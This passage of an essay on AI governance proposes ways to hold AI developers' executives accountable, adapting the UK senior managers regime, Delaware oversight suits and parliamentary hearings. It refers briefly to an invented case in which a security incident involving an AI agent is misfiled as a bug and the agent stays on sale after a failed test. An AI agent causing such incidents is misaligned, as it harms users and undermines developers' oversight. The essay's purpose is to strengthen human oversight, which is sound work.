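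The regime is slow (the fine came five years after the migration), and its limits are still uncertain. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. It also notes that the PRA's findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board, which leaves open whether a manager might be liable for failings by subordinates. That question would matter a great deal at an AI developer, where an on-call engineer may make the critical decision.

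### Fitting these models to AI developers

Delaware's model would need to let someone other than shareholders sue. A developer's shareholders are mostly its staff and investors, who tend to gain from fast releases, and harm to outsiders matters in an oversight claim only if it also harms the company. A legislature could let an attorney general bring such a claim when a board's neglect has endangered the public, and direct some of the money recovered to the people harmed.

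The new AI statutes help hold directors accountable because judges are more willing to find bad faith when directors let a company break the law, and a developer in California now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. A board that never asks whether staff follow the framework therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

The British model works because a bank can't operate without a licence and can't appoint a senior manager without the regulators' approval. None of the AI laws in California, New York or Illinois gives an official that power over a developer's executives. To copy the model, a legislature would have to create that power, choose the responsibilities that each company must allocate, and fund an agency whose staff can tell a good test from a bad one.

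The agency would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable step. Banks had detailed outsourcing rules before anyone judged Abarca by them, whereas AI developers disagree about quite basic matters. It could begin with steps that few people would dispute:

| Responsibility | A reasonable step | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a new model | Limit its permissions to what the tests support | Giving it an employee's permissions without reading the tests |
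| Classification of incidents | Have somebody independent recheck a sample | Letting one engineer's label keep a warning from the safety staff |
| Restart after a security incident | Ask for every earlier report of similar behaviour | Approving the restart from a list of repairs |
| Release | Give the board the caveats along with the conclusion | Reporting a review as complete while a test is running |
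| Reliance on an outside evaluator | Find out what the evaluator could not examine | Passing on a favourable conclusion without its limits |

The size of the penalties would also matter. A fine of £81,620 would mean little to an executive whose shares are worth tens of millions. A ban from similar jobs would hurt more, and so would losing deferred pay. British banking rules make banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for years, which suits decisions whose effects take a long time to appear.

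A developer could write statements of responsibility for its executives next month, without waiting for any of this, and file them with its board. The statements would have no legal force, but after an incident they would show which executive had been responsible for the restart.

### Answering to a parliament

Parliaments act faster than regulators but have less power. Within two weeks of TSB's failed migration, the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned the bank's chief executive, Paul Pester, in public. After a second hearing in June 2018, the committee wrote to TSB's chairman that it had lost confidence in Pester. He left in September, reportedly with about £1.7 million.

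The committee could make Pester explain himself and publicly judge his explanation, but it could not dismiss him. The bank's board decided how to respond. Nobody can show that the hearings caused him to lose his job, because customers were still having trouble with the bank that summer and the board had its own reasons. But the committee gave its judgement within two months, while the regulators didn't fine TSB until December 2022.

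The leading American AI developers are harder for other countries' parliaments to hold to account. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined repeated invitations from a UK House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. That November, politicians from nine countries questioned one of his executives beside an empty chair left for Zuckerberg. The executive could truthfully say that he had not taken part in some of the decisions they asked about.

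A committee can get more from a hearing if it asks questions whose answers it can check, such as who approved a restart and on what date, and asks to see the approval. Asking witnesses whether they take safety seriously is less useful because they will all say yes. A witness who doesn't know an answer can send it in writing by a fixed date. The committee can then call the witness back and pass what it has learned to an official who can impose a penalty.

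Without that last step, the company may decide that a difficult hearing before politicians is worth enduring. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that regulators' warnings have little force if nobody expects an order to follow. They give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

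### Scapegoats, defensive objections and silence

The best reason to hold named individuals responsible is that companies can absorb fines. Shareholders pay them, and the executive who took the risk may already have left with a bonus. Someone who expects to be held personally responsible has a reason to read a letter before vouching for it.

There is limited evidence that holding senior managers personally accountable works. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the senior managers regime, roughly 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said it was improving individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working.

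A company may name the people responsible for a failure instead of explaining why it happened. Symantec looked decisive when it quickly fired employees over its test certificates, but the firings did not explain why the practice had gone on for six years.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a name on every decision so that a committee can't obscure who made it, and they want any review to also cover the conditions in which that person worked. An investigator can ask whether a competent colleague in the same job, with the same information and deadline, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person who happened to be on duty won't prevent the next incident, and the investigator should ask who set the deadline.

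A written statement of responsibilities makes scapegoating harder, because the company has to name the responsible person before anything goes wrong. A chief executive could still give the riskiest responsibilities to someone junior, so the person named should also have the authority and budget to do the job.

People may also protect themselves by objecting to everything. If a safety researcher knows she will face questions after a disaster, her safest course is to record a vague concern about every release. Her boss will soon stop reading her concerns and will miss the serious one. Companies could discourage this by asking each objector what evidence would change her mind, since it's difficult to invent a good answer for forty releases a year.

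Silence about mistakes is a greater danger than either of these. In 2001 Denmark's parliament let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes in confidence and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, presumably because controllers began reporting mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital units whose nurses thought well of their managers had higher rates of detected drug errors, apparently because the nurses were more willing to talk about them. She studied only eight units, so this is suggestive at best. But a board that plans to reward teams for reporting few incidents might discourage them from reporting the incidents they have.

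AI developers could borrow a rule from American aviation. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty if there was no accident or crime. The engineer who filed the January incident as a bug could use such a rule to correct his mistake, but the engineer who wrote a backdated approval in April could not, because he did it on purpose.

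Protection for honest mistakes doesn't have to extend to people who retaliate. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter that raised concerns at the bank. That was nearly eight times what Abarca paid. An AI regulator could reasonably set fines for retaliation and honest mistakes in a similar proportion.

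### Judging the decision by what people knew

Rosenbacke and colleagues answer these fears mainly by proposing that reviewers judge the decision, not its outcome. Someone who took a risk carefully but got a bad result would then have nothing to fear from a good record and less reason to hide it.

It is fair to judge a decision by what was known when it was made, but reviewers find this difficult. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate the quality of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, and the students knew the odds the surgeon had faced. Those who read that the patient had died rated the decision lower than those who read that he had lived. Students showed this bias even when they agreed that the outcome shouldn't count.

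Reviewers could read a sample of each month's decisions straight away, before anyone knows how they will turn out, because telling reviewers to ignore the outcome isn't enough. If they approve of a launch in March, a board that judges the same launch reckless in May would have to explain why.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports contrary evidence from a ten-month forecasting tournament, in which more than a thousand people were randomly assigned to different kinds of accountability. People accountable for their results made more accurate forecasts than people accountable for their methods, but were worse at sharing useful knowledge. A mixture of the two had some of the benefits of both.

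Forecasters make many predictions and find out fairly soon whether they were right. An executive might approve only 20 risky releases in a career. Suppose a competent one faces a 5 per cent chance of an incident each time. The chance of at least one incident in 20 releases is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

A single incident is therefore poor evidence against her. The chance of four or more incidents is less than 2 per cent, so a board should look closely at an executive who has had four, even if the paperwork for each was excellent.

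People also cannot avoid responsibility by knowing very little. Abarca's regulator found that he should have looked further before he reassured the board, even though it did not find that he knew the platform would fail. Reviewers should consider both what a person knew and what he or she could reasonably have found out at the time.

By that standard, the chief operating officer in the invented case shouldn't lose her job over the launch of 9 March, because she had considered the objection and answered it. But she left the agent on sale after the week-long test ended badly, even though she could have read the result in a few minutes. Losing a year's bonus for that would be reasonable. The chief executive should also lose some of his bonus if he assigned nobody to check when waivers expired.
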